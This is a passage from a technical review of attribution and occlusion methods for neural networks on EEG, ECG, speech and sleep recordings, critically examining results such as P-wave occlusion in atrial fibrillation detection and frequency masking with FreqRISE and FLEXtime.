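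In the example, right-hand movements do not increase alpha over the right hemisphere, though someone who read this map as a picture of the brain would conclude that they do. Schirrmeister and colleagues give the same warning about their own alpha map, and say the positive correlation on the right may be there because the network was cancelling common noise. A perturbation map is also the wrong tool for the surgeon Haufe and colleagues mention, who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue.

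The map is still correct about the classifier. Replacing C4 with its average of 2.5 changes the outputs to 3.5, 6.5, 1.5 and 4.5, so two of the four answers are now wrong. A loose electrode at C4 would be a problem for anyone using this decoder, and they could have seen that from the map.

The earlier correlation map is better than the perturbation map for finding which electrode contains information about the movement, but it can't establish what the network used. Over the four unaltered trials, the correlation with the output is exactly 0 for C4 and 0.55 for C3. An investigator with both maps can look for electrodes that strongly affect the output but have no relation to the class. These are good candidates for electrodes the network uses to cancel noise.

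Statisticians call a variable like C4 a suppressor. It is independent of the class on its own but improves the prediction when combined with another variable, here by showing how much of C3 is noise. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues tested attribution methods on artificial data with known suppressors. Many methods rated the suppressors as important, including gradient-based methods, LRP, Shapley-based scores and permutation importance, a perturbation method that shuffles one variable across trials. Switching from perturbation to another attribution method is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

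Wilming (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores mathematically for a classification problem with two variables. Several methods give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the two variables are correlated. Shapley-based methods give it different scores depending on how they handle missing values. In the second trial in the table, for example, replacing missing electrodes with their averages gives C4 a Shapley value of −1.5. Averaging the output over the trials that match the remaining electrode gives C4 a value of 0, but only because each value of C3 occurs in a single trial of this small table.

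Wilming draws a stronger conclusion, that suppressors also undermine the use of faithfulness as a stand-in for the correctness of an explanation. A method that gave C4 a high score would do well on a deletion test, because removing C4 damages the predictions. That high score is right if the explanation is meant to show what the network uses, but wrong if it is meant to show where the movement appears in the recording. The criticism is therefore right about a common use of these tests, but it is not an objection to faithfulness as a description of the network. It is unclear how often suppressors distort maps of real recordings. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* calls their practical effect hard to estimate and recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

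### Only the features someone thought of

Perturbing amplitudes can only show whether a network uses amplitudes. Schirrmeister and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They designed their maps to show how networks use band power, which neuroscientists had studied for decades, so the maps would not identify a feature nobody had described before. The deep network may well use such features. Its mistakes followed a significantly different pattern from those of a shallower network they had built specifically to compute band power, and they take this as a hint that the deep network also used other features.

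The restriction comes partly from the Fourier transform. Its amplitudes describe a whole window at once, so the map can't show whether a burst of beta came at the start or the end of the window. It also can't isolate the shape of a wave, which depends on the relative phases of several frequencies. The growing oscillations that Hartmann and colleagues saw in the last layer are one such pattern. Adding noise to each amplitude separately would spread the pattern's effect thinly over many frequencies, so an investigator looking only for peaks in the known bands could easily miss it.

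The studies of robot videos had to choose between perturbing voltages and perturbing frequencies. Behncke and colleagues had reason to prefer voltages, because the linear classifier of voltages had worked better. In the pouring task, the network's accuracy across people also correlated more strongly with that classifier's accuracy (0.91) than with that of common spatial patterns (0.29). Comparing the network with older methods is a sensible way to decide what to perturb, but it requires an older method with known features that already works on the task. Where no such method exists, a blank or noisy map could mean that the network ignores the perturbed property, that the property's effects cancel over trials, or that the investigator perturbed the wrong thing.

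## Atrial fibrillation in the ECG: blanking named parts of the heartbeat

Cardiologists have names for the parts of a heartbeat and know which parts change in which disease. Researchers can therefore test a network trained on ECGs by blanking out those named parts instead of sliding a window along the recording. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* (Mishra, Adam and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the heart's upper chambers (the atria) quiver instead of contracting together.

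An ECG machine records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. As Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification*, a normal beat begins with the P wave, a small bump that lasts about 0.08 seconds and appears when the atria activate. The QRS complex follows, a sharp spike of about the same length that appears when the main chambers, the ventricles, activate. Its highest point is the R peak. The T wave lasts about 0.16 seconds and appears as the ventricles recover.

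Atrial fibrillation has two main signs in the ECG, according to *SS-SWT and SI-CNN*. Small, fast fibrillatory waves replace the P waves, and the time between R peaks varies irregularly. Many detection algorithms rely on the irregular timing because R peaks are easy to find. The change in the P waves is harder to use, and *Decoding 2.3 million ECGs* notes that fibrillatory waves can look like P waves. A network could therefore plausibly learn to detect the disorder from the timing of R peaks alone.

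### The same interval in every beat

The network has 14 million parameters and takes ten seconds of ECG from all 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second. Mishra and colleagues developed it on 67,432 recordings, including 9,628 with atrial fibrillation, and used a fifth of the recordings only to choose the best version. For the occlusion test, they used 20,000 recordings from a separate collection, including 1,308 with atrial fibrillation.

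They located the R peaks in lead II with standard software. In each beat, they then occluded the interval containing the P wave, the QRS complex or the T wave in all 12 leads at once. They had to place each interval at a fixed distance from the R peak because a recording with atrial fibrillation has no P waves to search for.

Removing any tenth of a recording might make a network less accurate, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the removed part mattered more than the rest. Mishra and colleagues therefore added a control in which they occluded the same total duration at random positions. They measured ROC–AUC and sensitivity. ROC–AUC is the probability that a random recording with atrial fibrillation gets a higher score than a random one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Sensitivity is the share of recordings with atrial fibrillation that the network detects, i.e.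 gives a probability of at least 0.5.

| Occluded part | ROC–AUC | Fall in ROC–AUC | Sensitivity | Fall in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | – | 0.871 | – |
| P-wave interval | 0.707 | 0.268 | 0.196 | 0.674 |
| QRS complex | 0.726 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.808 |
| T wave | 0.956 | 0.019 | 0.606 | 0.265 |
| Random positions | 0.962 | 0.014 | 0.761 | 0.110 |

Occluding the P-wave interval lowered ROC–AUC about 20 times as much as occluding random positions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the network's behaviour matches the diagnostic criteria and does not depend on an incidental correlate. They link the P-wave result to the first diagnostic sign of the disorder and the QRS result to the second, since removing the QRS complexes destroys the irregular rhythm.

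The table is strong evidence that the output depends on these two intervals, but much weaker evidence of what the network uses in them.

### Removing a wave that isn't there

Occluding the P-wave interval reduced the number of detected atrial fibrillation cases from about 1,139 to 256. Recordings with atrial fibrillation have no P waves, so a network that only checked for P waves should still have detected the disorder.

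One explanation is that the network recognises the fibrillatory waves themselves, which the occlusion removes. Another is that the replacement looks like a P wave. Mishra and colleagues used zero as the replacement value in their other occlusion tests, and probably here too, although they don't specify it. They scaled each recording so that its 1st percentile became −1 and its 99th became +1, which puts zero halfway between the two and not necessarily at the ECG's resting level. If those percentiles are −0.4 and 1.0 millivolts, every occluded interval becomes a plateau 0.3 millivolts above the resting level, just before the QRS complex, where a P wave would be. Normal P waves are usually lower than that. In recordings with deep downward spikes, the midpoint is closer to the resting level, so the problem would vary between recordings.

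Specificity, the share of recordings without atrial fibrillation that the network classifies correctly, would help to tell these explanations apart, but the table doesn't include it. Occlusion removes P waves from healthy recordings, so specificity should fall if the network treats missing P waves as a sign of the disorder, but not if it responds to the plateau as it would to a P wave. Repeating the test with a straight line between the two ends of each gap would also help, because a straight line has no plateau.

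The lack of specificity matters for the T wave as well. Mishra and colleagues write that the T wave contributes far less than the other regions, citing the fall of 0.019 in ROC–AUC. But the share of missed cases tripled, from 13% to 39%. The occlusion may have lowered the scores of nearly all recordings, which would leave their order much the same but push many recordings with atrial fibrillation below the threshold of 0.5. Alternatively, the network may use the T-wave region a little. Fibrillatory waves continue throughout the beat, so this region contains them too. *Detection of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation from Dynamic ECG Recordings* reports that another network's heatmaps emphasised the area around the T wave as well as the flat stretches where P waves should be.

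### Random gaps as a control

Unlike the P-wave test, the random control leaves most P waves intact. At 75 beats a minute, occluding 0.08 seconds per beat removes one second of the recording, but gaps of the same size at random positions leave about four in five P waves untouched. The network averages its responses over the whole recording, so the intact beats can make up for the damaged ones. Part of the twentyfold difference could therefore arise because the P-wave test removes the evidence from every beat, rather than because the evidence is especially important in any one beat.

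Training may also have made the control look too harmless. Mishra and colleagues randomly altered the training recordings, including with short signal drop-outs and masked leads, but kept the labels the same. The network therefore learned to give the same answer despite such gaps. The control's random gaps resemble these drop-outs, while a gap at the same place in every beat is further from the training data, since the network probably never encountered one.

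The T-wave test is a better control for both problems because its gaps also recur in every beat and were just as unfamiliar. Blanking the P-wave interval lowers ROC–AUC 14 times as much as blanking the T wave, but it lowers sensitivity only 2.5 times as much. Some of the missed cases are therefore probably due to recurring gaps in general.

Duration also complicates the comparison, because all three regions share a single random control. A normal T wave lasts twice as long as a P wave or a QRS complex. Unless Mishra and colleagues occluded intervals of equal length, the control can't match all three.

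### Rhythm and a receptive field of 0.31 seconds

Occluding the QRS complex removes both the shape of the spike and the most obvious marker of the rhythm. Some information about the rhythm remains, because the T waves are still there and the gaps mark where the beats were. So the test can't show whether the network depended on the shape or the timing.

The architecture offers a clue. The first filter covers 7 samples and moves two samples at a time, and a pooling step then averages three neighbouring responses and halves the resolution again. After that, one step corresponds to four original samples. The longest path through the remaining layers has filters of 15, 15, 5, 3 and 3 steps, so the receptive field is

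7 + 2 × 2 + 4 × (14 + 14 + 4 + 2 + 2) = 155 samples,

or 0.31 seconds. (The weights in these layers add up to about 13.4 million, which matches the published size of the network without its channel-attention parts, so the calculation is unlikely to have missed a long filter.) Two R peaks fit into 0.31 seconds only at a heart rate above 190.

A single filter response therefore cannot compare one R–R interval with the next, or even measure one at ordinary heart rates. The channel-attention parts and the final pooling step combine information from the whole recording, but they do so by averaging over time. These averages can reflect how many beats there are, or how often a QRS complex comes soon after a T wave, so irregular beats would affect them somewhat. But this is an indirect way to detect irregularity, which casts doubt on the claim that the QRS result reflects the second diagnostic criterion.

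A P wave and the QRS complex after it fit into 0.31 seconds, so the network could have learned to detect a QRS complex with no P wave before it. Occluding either region would disrupt this single feature, as with the product x₁x₂, which would explain why the two occlusions lower ROC–AUC by nearly the same amount. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the table about as well as the idea that the network uses two separate criteria.

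Shifting whole beats would test the role of rhythm more directly. An investigator could take a recording with atrial fibrillation and lengthen or shorten the flat stretches between beats until the R peaks are evenly spaced. This would change only the timing of the beats and preserve the shape of every QRS complex.

### The maps beside the test

Mishra and colleagues also show sliding-window occlusion maps, with zero as the replacement value. They call these saliency maps, although they are not based on gradients. In a recording without atrial fibrillation, the largest changes formed narrow bands at the QRS complexes and in the intervals between them. In a recording with atrial fibrillation, the largest changes were spread more widely between the R peaks.

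They treat these maps as descriptive, on the grounds that a map can't establish that the decision depends on the highlighted part. That is too cautious for an occlusion map, which measures this dependence for the recording it shows. But the maps cover only two recordings, and the colours are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each, so a largest change of 0.001 looks the same as one of 0.5. Occlusion scores can be close to zero when the network's probability is below 0.05 or above 0.95, as at least 76% of the probabilities were in each test collection.

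To compare with a gradient method, they computed integrated gradients from a reference of zeros and summed the absolute scores over the leads. They then deleted time points in order of score, highest first. This ranking was much better than chance. Deleting the top 10% lowered ROC–AUC by 0.072, against 0.010 for random points, and deleting half lowered it by 0.314, against 0.032.

Integrated gradients still seems to have missed a lot. If the P-wave interval makes up roughly a tenth of a recording, occluding it did almost four times as much damage as deleting the tenth that integrated gradients ranked highest. The deleted points were scattered, so the network may have partly compensated using their neighbours. Another possible reason is that integrated gradients scales each score by the sample's distance from the reference, here zero. Where the resting level is near zero, the method therefore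 tends to underrate the small fibrillatory waves and favour the tall QRS complexes.

### Occluding whole leads

When Mishra and colleagues occluded one lead at a time and kept the other 11, ROC–AUC changed by at most 0.0019, and by 0.0016 for lead II. Yet lead II was the best single lead in a separate test on 64,529 recordings. The network reached an ROC–AUC of 0.968 with lead II alone, compared with 0.978 with all 12 leads and 0.779 with lead III alone.

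This is the same redundancy as in the step detector. It is partly built into the ECG, because lead II is by definition the sum of leads I and III, and three more leads are calculated from the same arm and leg electrodes. A network that has the other leads loses no information when lead II is removed.

Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, studied a network that can assign several diagnoses to the same recording. It has convolutional layers followed by a recurrent layer and a transformer, and gives separate probabilities for a normal ECG and four groups of abnormalities. For each class, they masked one lead at a time and averaged the fall in that class's probability over the recordings that belong to it.

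| Class | Leads with the largest fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Normal | V3 (0.092), aVF (0.091), V2 (0.086) |
| Myocardial infarction | III (0.047), I (0.034), aVL (0.024) |
| ST or T-wave change | V1 (0.043), aVF (0.028), III (0.021) |
| Conduction disturbance | V1 (0.044), II (0.039), V3 (0.031) |
| Hypertrophy | V1 (0.064), V6 (0.039), V5 (0.022) |

All of these are small, as expected with redundant leads. The order within a row is also not very reliable, because some differences are tiny and the map comes from a single trained network.

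The network can't be using doctors' usual rule for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, although that row of the table looks the most convincing. Doctors often diagnose hypertrophy by adding the depth of the downward spike in V1 to the height of the upward spike in V5 or V6, and these are exactly the three leads in the table. But Tassaddiq and colleagues rescaled every lead separately to a standard deviation of 1, so the input no longer contains the voltages in millivolts that the rule requires. The network must be using something else in those leads, such as the shape of the waves. An attribution that highlights the textbook leads is therefore not evidence that the network uses the textbook rule.

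They also masked short time windows and plotted the resulting probabilities, but without a random control like the one for atrial fibrillation. For a few recordings, they added Grad-CAM maps and scores from GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients over several references. They didn't measure how well the methods agree. They present all these results as material for auditing the network, not as evidence about the heart.

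### Filling the gap with a plausible heartbeat

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions*, fill the gap with a realistic segment instead of a constant value. Their method, CausalConceptTS, works with any classifier. They tested it on a state-space model, another kind of network for sequences. The model distinguished recordings with an inferior myocardial infarction (damage to the lower wall of the heart) from healthy ones with a ROC–AUC of 0.972.

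The replacements come from a diffusion model. During training, it learns to remove noise that the researchers added to real segments. To fill a gap, it starts with pure noise and removes it over 200 steps, while the rest of the recording stays fixed and guides the result. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff trained one such generator on recordings with an infarction and another on healthy recordings. For a segment S, such as all the T waves, the causal effect is

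log₂ E[f(x with S from the infarction generator)] − log₂ E[f(x with S from the healthy generator)],

where f is the predicted probability of an infarction and E is the average over repeated fillings, 40 in their experiments. They average the effect over all recordings with an infarction. A value of 1 means that infarction-like T waves double the predicted probability compared with healthy ones.

They compare this with PredDiff, an attribution that is closer to ordinary occlusion:

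log₂ f(x) − log₂ E[f(x with S from a general generator)].

PredDiff and the causal effect can have opposite signs. Suppose a patient with an infarction has unusually mild T waves, and the classifier gives the original recording an infarction probability of 0.5. Replacing the T waves with typical infarction ones would give an average probability of 0.8, and replacing them with healthy ones would give 0.4. The causal effect is then log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1. PredDiff uses the general generator, which learns from both classes together. If it produces both kinds of T wave equally often, the average is 0.6, and PredDiff gives log₂(0.5/0.6) = −0.26.

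Sign changes of this kind also appeared in the real results. Both methods found that the QRS complex in leads II, III and aVF raised the predicted probability of an infarction, but for the T wave in lead III, PredDiff was negative and the causal effect was positive. For the P wave, the causal effect was positive in leads I, II and III, while PredDiff was positive only in lead II and negative in lead III.

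Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff consider the causal results better because they agree more closely with the medical literature, but this is not a strong argument. The causal effect compares infarction-like segments with healthy ones, so it should be positive for any segment in which the classifier has learned to tell the two apart. Almost any good classifier would be expected to give a positive sign. In the example with the mild T waves, neither number is wrong. PredDiff describes the patient's actual T waves, which were less suspicious than average. The causal effect replaces the T waves in both terms and describes how the classifier responds to the difference that the disease typically makes in that segment. This is closer to a question about the disease, but it depends on how well the generators have learned that difference.

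Realistic filling doesn't completely avoid out-of-distribution inputs either. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff acknowledge that putting a healthy segment into a diseased recording pushes the generator slightly beyond its training data, and that they don't adjust for other differences between the patients. To score a single lead, they fill the segment in all leads together, so that the generator can't copy it from neighbouring leads, and then restore the original signal in every other lead. If the scored lead is lead III, it will generally no longer equal lead II minus lead I, as it must in any real ECG.

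Generated segments could answer some questions about atrial fibrillation that flat gaps can't. A generator trained on healthy recordings could insert P waves into a recording with atrial fibrillation without changing the irregular rhythm. If the predicted probability fell sharply, the network would be responding to P waves and not to a flat gap. Replacing each QRS complex with another realistic one at the same place would change its shape but not its timing. CausalConceptTS in its current form can't do the reverse test of giving an irregular heart a regular rhythm, because it keeps the position and length of every segment fixed.

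## Spoken digits and sleep recordings: hiding frequencies instead of moments

A flat gap can erase a P wave, but it removes little of a pitch or rhythm that lasts throughout the recording, such as the brain rhythms during finger tapping. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that classifies single sine waves by frequency, where no peak or trough matters more than another.

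Suppose a recording of 1,000 samples contains ten cycles of a sine wave with amplitude 1. Setting any 100 consecutive samples to zero removes one cycle and lowers the amplitude at ten cycles in the Fourier transform from 1 to 0.9, while no other frequency rises above about 0.1. A network that picks the strongest frequency therefore gives the same answer wherever the gap is. Even if the gap covers half the recording, the correct frequency still has an amplitude of 0.5, and the next strongest has only about a third. But setting the amplitude at ten cycles to zero in the Fourier transform removes the whole wave and leaves a flat line.

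The amplitude noise for the movement networks also acted on frequencies, but changed each only slightly. The methods in this section remove frequencies completely, or nearly so.

### Averaging over random masks

Removing one frequency at a time would miss redundant evidence, just as a small sliding window does. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, instead hide many parts of the input at once, in random combinations. They developed the method for images:

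1. Draw a random mask Mᵢ, which keeps each part of the input with probability p and sets the rest to zero.
2. Run the network on the masked input x ⊙ Mᵢ and record the output f for the class of interest.
3. Repeat this N times.
4. Give each part λ the score S(λ) = (1/Np) · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ).

The method adds the network's output for each mask to the score of every part that the mask kept. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the score as the mean prediction when the part is included.

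Suppose a network outputs 1 if it receives tone A or tone B, and 0 otherwise, so a third tone, C, has no effect. If a signal contains all three, removing one tone at a time doesn't change the output, and each tone gets an occlusion score of 0. With random masks that keep each tone with probability p = 0.5, A and B get a score of 1, while C gets 0.75, because three quarters of the masks keep A or B. If the network needed both tones, A and B would get 0.5 and C would get 0.25. Random masking separates used from unused tones in both cases, but it gives an unused tone the average output over all masks instead of zero. With 3,000 masks, chance also moves the scores in the first case by about 0.02, so the unused frequencies of a real signal form an uneven background.

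Petsiuk and colleagues generate their masks on a coarse grid and enlarge them by interpolation. Masking each pixel independently would allow far too many combinations to sample well, and the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels could themselves affect the output.

*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) applies the masks to a signal's Fourier transform and converts the result back into samples for the network. It can also mask a short-time Fourier transform, which computes a separate spectrum for each of many short windows, so the map shows both when and at which frequency the evidence occurs.

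The artificial signals are sums of sine waves, and a signal's class depends on which of the frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per recording it contains, giving 16 classes. One fully connected network was trained on signals with little noise and another on signals with strong noise. Both classified noise-free signals with 100% accuracy. For a signal with K informative frequencies, the localisation score is the percentage of those frequencies that an explanation method ranks in its top K. On the network trained with little noise, integrated gradients and LRP scored 99.1% and FreqRISE scored 100%. On the network trained with strong noise, FreqRISE still scored 100%, but integrated gradients fell to 52.4% and LRP to 63.8%.

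Brüsch and colleagues attribute this fall to gradient methods being sensitive to noise in the data. However, the test signals were noise-free, so the difference must come from what the two networks had learned. The network trained on noisy signals may respond slightly to uninformative frequencies without making mistakes, and a gradient method that assigned those frequencies some importance would then be correct.

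The raw FreqRISE maps are also nearly flat. Their entropy, which measures how widely the scores are spread, is 7.09 out of a maximum of 7.16 for 1,281 frequencies. Keeping only the top 0.3% of scores lowers it to 1.17, about the same as for the gradient methods. But this keeps about four frequencies, which is the maximum number of informative ones, and nobody would know that maximum for a real signal.

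### Spoken digits and the sex of the speaker

The real recordings come from AudioMNIST, in which 60 people say each digit from 0 to 9 fifty times. Brüsch and colleagues used two one-dimensional convolutional networks on raw audio at 8,000 samples a second. One identified the digit with 96.9% accuracy, and the other identified the speaker's sex with 98.6% accuracy. Each map required 10,000 masks. With fewer masks, the method still found the relevant frequencies but separated them less well from the irrelevant ones.

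To compare the methods, they deleted up to half of the features, starting with the highest-scored, and computed the area under the curve of the true class's probability. A lower area is better.

| Task | What the scores refer to | Integrated gradients | LRP | RISE or FreqRISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Moments | **0.121** | 0.144 | 0.207 |
| Digit | Frequencies | 0.150 | 0.128 | **0.119** |
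| Digit | Both | 0.127 | 0.134 | **0.076** |
| Sex | Moments | 0.250 | **0.231** | 0.266 |
| Sex | Frequencies | 0.232 | 0.235 | **0.226** |
| Sex | Both | **0.212** | 0.228 | 0.230 |

Random masks did worst when they hid moments and best when they hid frequencies, except on digits, where hiding both worked better still. This makes sense because a spoken digit depends on the order of its sounds as well as their frequencies. But comparing the results from hiding both with those of gradient methods isn't quite fair, because FreqRISE's random masks used smooth, overlapping windows, while the gradient methods had to use separate windows with sharp edges.

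The differences between methods are less informative for the speaker's sex. The curves cover only half the features, so an area of 0.23 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.46, which is close to chance for two classes. Deleting features seems to reduce the network to guessing early on, whichever method ranks them. The test also sets features to zero, as FreqRISE does when computing its scores, which probably favours FreqRISE over methods that only use gradients.

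### Relevance through a Fourier layer

Vielhaben and colleagues obtain frequency scores without masking. They add an inverse Fourier transform as a layer in front of the trained network, so the combined network takes the spectrum as input. The original network still receives the same samples and needs no retraining. LRP then distributes relevance back to the samples as usual, and through the added layer to the frequencies.

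Let aₖ(n) be the amount that frequency k contributes to sample n, so that xₙ = Σₖ aₖ(n). If the sample has relevance Rₙ, the relevance of frequency k is

Rₖ = Σₙ aₖ(n) · Rₙ / xₙ.

For example, suppose a sample has a value of 2, with 3 coming from one frequency and −1 from another. If the sample's relevance is 4, the first frequency receives 6 and the second receives −2, which still add up to 4. In the sine-wave recording, every sample comes from the same single frequency, so that frequency receives all the relevance, however the relevance is distributed over time.

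They tested this on the same kind of artificial signals, with a smaller network and ten times as many training examples as in the FreqRISE test. They measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the informative frequencies. LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all scored 0.94 with little noise and 0.80 with strong noise, while plain gradients scored 0.51 and 0.46. The three equal scores should be counted as one result, because these methods give nearly the same results on a network this close to linear. The scores suggest that training on noisy signals need not harm gradient methods as much as it did in the FreqRISE test, although the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

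For the digit network, LRP generally did best in deletion and insertion tests, followed by integrated gradients, gradient times input and plain gradients. With deletion over time, the area was 0.28 for LRP and 0.35 for integrated gradients. The FreqRISE tests ranked these two in the opposite order on the same data set and architecture, but they deleted fewer features and ignored negative relevance, so the ranking of two methods evidently depends on such details.

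The frequency maps for the network that classifies the speaker's sex can also be compared with known properties of voices. The lowest frequency of a voice, its fundamental, is typically between 85 and 155 Hz for men and between 165 and 255 Hz for women. In recordings of men, the highest average relevance was between 99 and 156 Hz and in two narrow bands near multiples of the fundamental. In recordings of women, it was between 182 and 255 Hz and between 392 and 487 Hz.

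A more convincing test used a network with a known fault. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to the training recordings of the digit zero only. The network then classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whatever the speaker said, so it clearly relied on the noise. The time-domain map showed this only as some relevance in the silence before and after the word, while the frequency map showed relevance concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

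They also report that a network for single heartbeats relied on the mean of the signal, because the mean had the highest relevance in 44.3% of test recordings. This conclusion is less certain, since a component's relevance grows with its size and the mean may have been large. Adding a constant to each heartbeat and rerunning the network would test the conclusion directly.

### Learning which bands to keep

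Random masking spends most of its runs on combinations that reveal little. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, search for a good mask instead, as other researchers had done for moments in time. They pass the signal through a bank of L filters, each of which lets through one band of frequencies, and multiply each filtered signal by a number m between 0 and 1. The sum of the results goes into the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to minimise

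−y · log(yᴹ) + λ · max(mean(m) − r, 0),

where y and yᴹ are the predicted probabilities of the class with the original and the masked signal. The first term penalises losing the prediction. The second penalises keeping more than a share r of the bands, typically 5% to 15%. The network's weights don't change.

Brüsch and colleagues compared this method with FreqRISE, with gradient methods that used a Fourier layer, and with FreqMask, a similar search over single frequencies. They kept only the 10% of frequencies with the highest scores and measured the mean probability of the true class, where higher is better.

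| Method | Speaker's sex | Digit | Sleep stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.606 | 0.207 | 0.289 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.943 | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.970 | 0.604 | 0.714 |
| FreqRISE | 0.970 | 0.858 | 0.638 |
| FreqMask | 0.795 | 0.557 | 0.619 |
| FLEXtime | 0.968 | 0.907 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime clearly performed best on spoken digits. On sleep stages, its confidence interval overlapped with that of integrated gradients, and when the task was to identify the speaker's sex, four methods performed about equally well. FLEXtime had an advantage because the number and length of its filters were chosen using the same measure on validation data.

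The best method differed on other measures. On artificial signals with known informative bands, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.94 for FreqRISE and 0.90 for FLEXtime, which was not a significant difference, and 0.62 for integrated gradients. Across the six real tasks, three of which used transformers, FreqMask's maps were the simplest, while FLEXtime's were the smoothest and the least affected by small amounts of noise.

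For one recording of the digit six, FLEXtime highlighted high frequencies that the other methods didn't single out. Brüsch and colleagues then gave the network only those frequencies, and it still classified the recording as a six. This shows that those frequencies were sufficient, but the network might also have classified the recording correctly without them.

FLEXtime gives each frequency band one score for the whole recording, so it can't show when a rhythm mattered. In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) extend it to masks over time and frequency together, and add a penalty for highlighting regions that contain almost no signal. They report that no method did best on every measure for their two real data sets.

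### What a network uses to recognise sleep stages

Sleep recordings are a good test because experts already define sleep stages partly by frequency. Wakefulness often shows alpha waves, and the light stage N1 has mixed activity with more theta (4–7 Hz). N2 contains spindles (short bursts at 12–14 Hz) and K-complexes (large single waves). N3 is deep sleep with delta waves below 4 Hz, and REM can include sawtooth waves at 2–6 Hz.

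Brüsch and colleagues used a network that takes 30 seconds of signal from one electrode pair, and averaged its FLEXtime maps for each sleep stage. The averaged maps had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz for N2, near 2 Hz for N3, and near 5 and 24 Hz for REM. Integrated gradients showed the same peaks except the one at 24 Hz. Neither method showed alpha activity for wakefulness, perhaps because alpha is strongest at the back of the head and the electrodes were at the front.

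Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022), in *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features*, studied another network for the same kind of recording, from 78 healthy people. They gave its first layer 30 unusually long filters of 200 weights each, or two seconds, so that a whole waveform could fit into one filter. After training, they computed the spectrum of each filter and grouped similar spectra with a clustering algorithm. This gave three groups:

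- 3 filters for the lower beta band, around the frequency of spindles
- 16 filters mainly for faster activity, with some theta and alpha
- 11 filters mainly for delta and theta

They then perturbed the filters instead of the signal. First, they zeroed a whole group of filters and measured the change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for each sleep stage. Next, they removed one frequency band from a group's filters by zeroing it in the Fourier transform of the weights. Finally, they zeroed 25 neighbouring weights at a time within a single filter to find important parts of a waveform.

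This procedure shows which group of filters uses the band, whereas removing the band from the recording would affect all the filters. It also leaves the recording unaltered, although the later layers receive responses that did not occur in training.

| Stage | Mean F1 before perturbation | What the network relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 91.9 | Fast filters, but no single band |
| N1 | 38.6 | Beta in the fast filters, delta in the slow ones |
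| N2 | 79.2 | Beta in the spindle filters, delta in the slow ones |
| N3 | 67.9 | Mainly delta in the slow filters |
| REM | 67.4 | Delta and theta in the slow filters |

The results for N2 and N3 fit the experts' definitions well, but the network's reliance on beta for N1 does not. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the network recognised N1 so poorly.

Removing the fast filters harmed the network's recognition of wakefulness, but removing any single frequency band from them had little effect. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the network may use the shape of the waves. Redundancy is at least as likely, because these filters respond to several bands and the remaining ones may be enough. Removing two or three bands together would help decide between these explanations.

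In the waveform test, the first half second of one slow filter mattered for nearly every stage, and most for N1, N2 and REM. That segment resembles a vertex sharp wave, a known sign of N1. Segments of other filters that resemble K-complexes and spindles mattered somewhat for N2. These segments are positions within a filter, which slides along the whole recording, so they don't show when a wave occurred during sleep.

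LRP and the removal of whole groups gave the same order of importance for N2, N3 and REM, but not for wakefulness and N1. All these tests examined only the network with the best F1 out of ten. *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification* (2025) also examines the spectra of first-layer filters, in a different network. A spectrum only shows which frequencies a filter passes on, so finding out whether the later layers use them still requires some form of removal.

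Testing an attribution method by its agreement with the experts' bands can be misleading. Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, compared five gradient-based methods by correlating their scores over time with the strength of the band that defines each stage, a measure they call attribution fidelity. Integrated gradients had the highest correlations. But a network might recognise wakefulness without using alpha, as the FLEXtime maps suggest another network does. A faithful attribution would then do worse on this test than one that simply followed the alpha rhythm.

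### Masks for many electrodes

In *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) learned masks over frequency bands and electrodes together for three networks that distinguish positive from negative emotions in two-second EEG segments. They replaced the masked parts with values that a small additional network generates from the whole spectrum, rather than with zeros. To avoid out-of-distribution inputs, they added a penalty that pulls these values towards the training data of the person whose recordings are most similar.

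For EEGNet, one of the networks, they averaged the masks over all segments and set half of the components to zero. Accuracy was 84.9% when they removed the lower-scored half and 48.5%, about chance, when they removed the higher-scored half. They also tested easyPEASI, which replaces one band at a time with random noise, and it was much worse at identifying the important components. Masks for individual segments also worked less well than the averaged mask, with accuracies of 72.6% and 50.8% respectively.

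The penalty brought the altered signals closer to the real ones by a statistical measure, but it barely changed the outcome of the removal test. Performance fell by an average of 0.358 without the penalty and 0.364 with it. The removal test itself creates unusual signals by setting components to zero, so this result doesn't show that out-of-distribution inputs are harmless.

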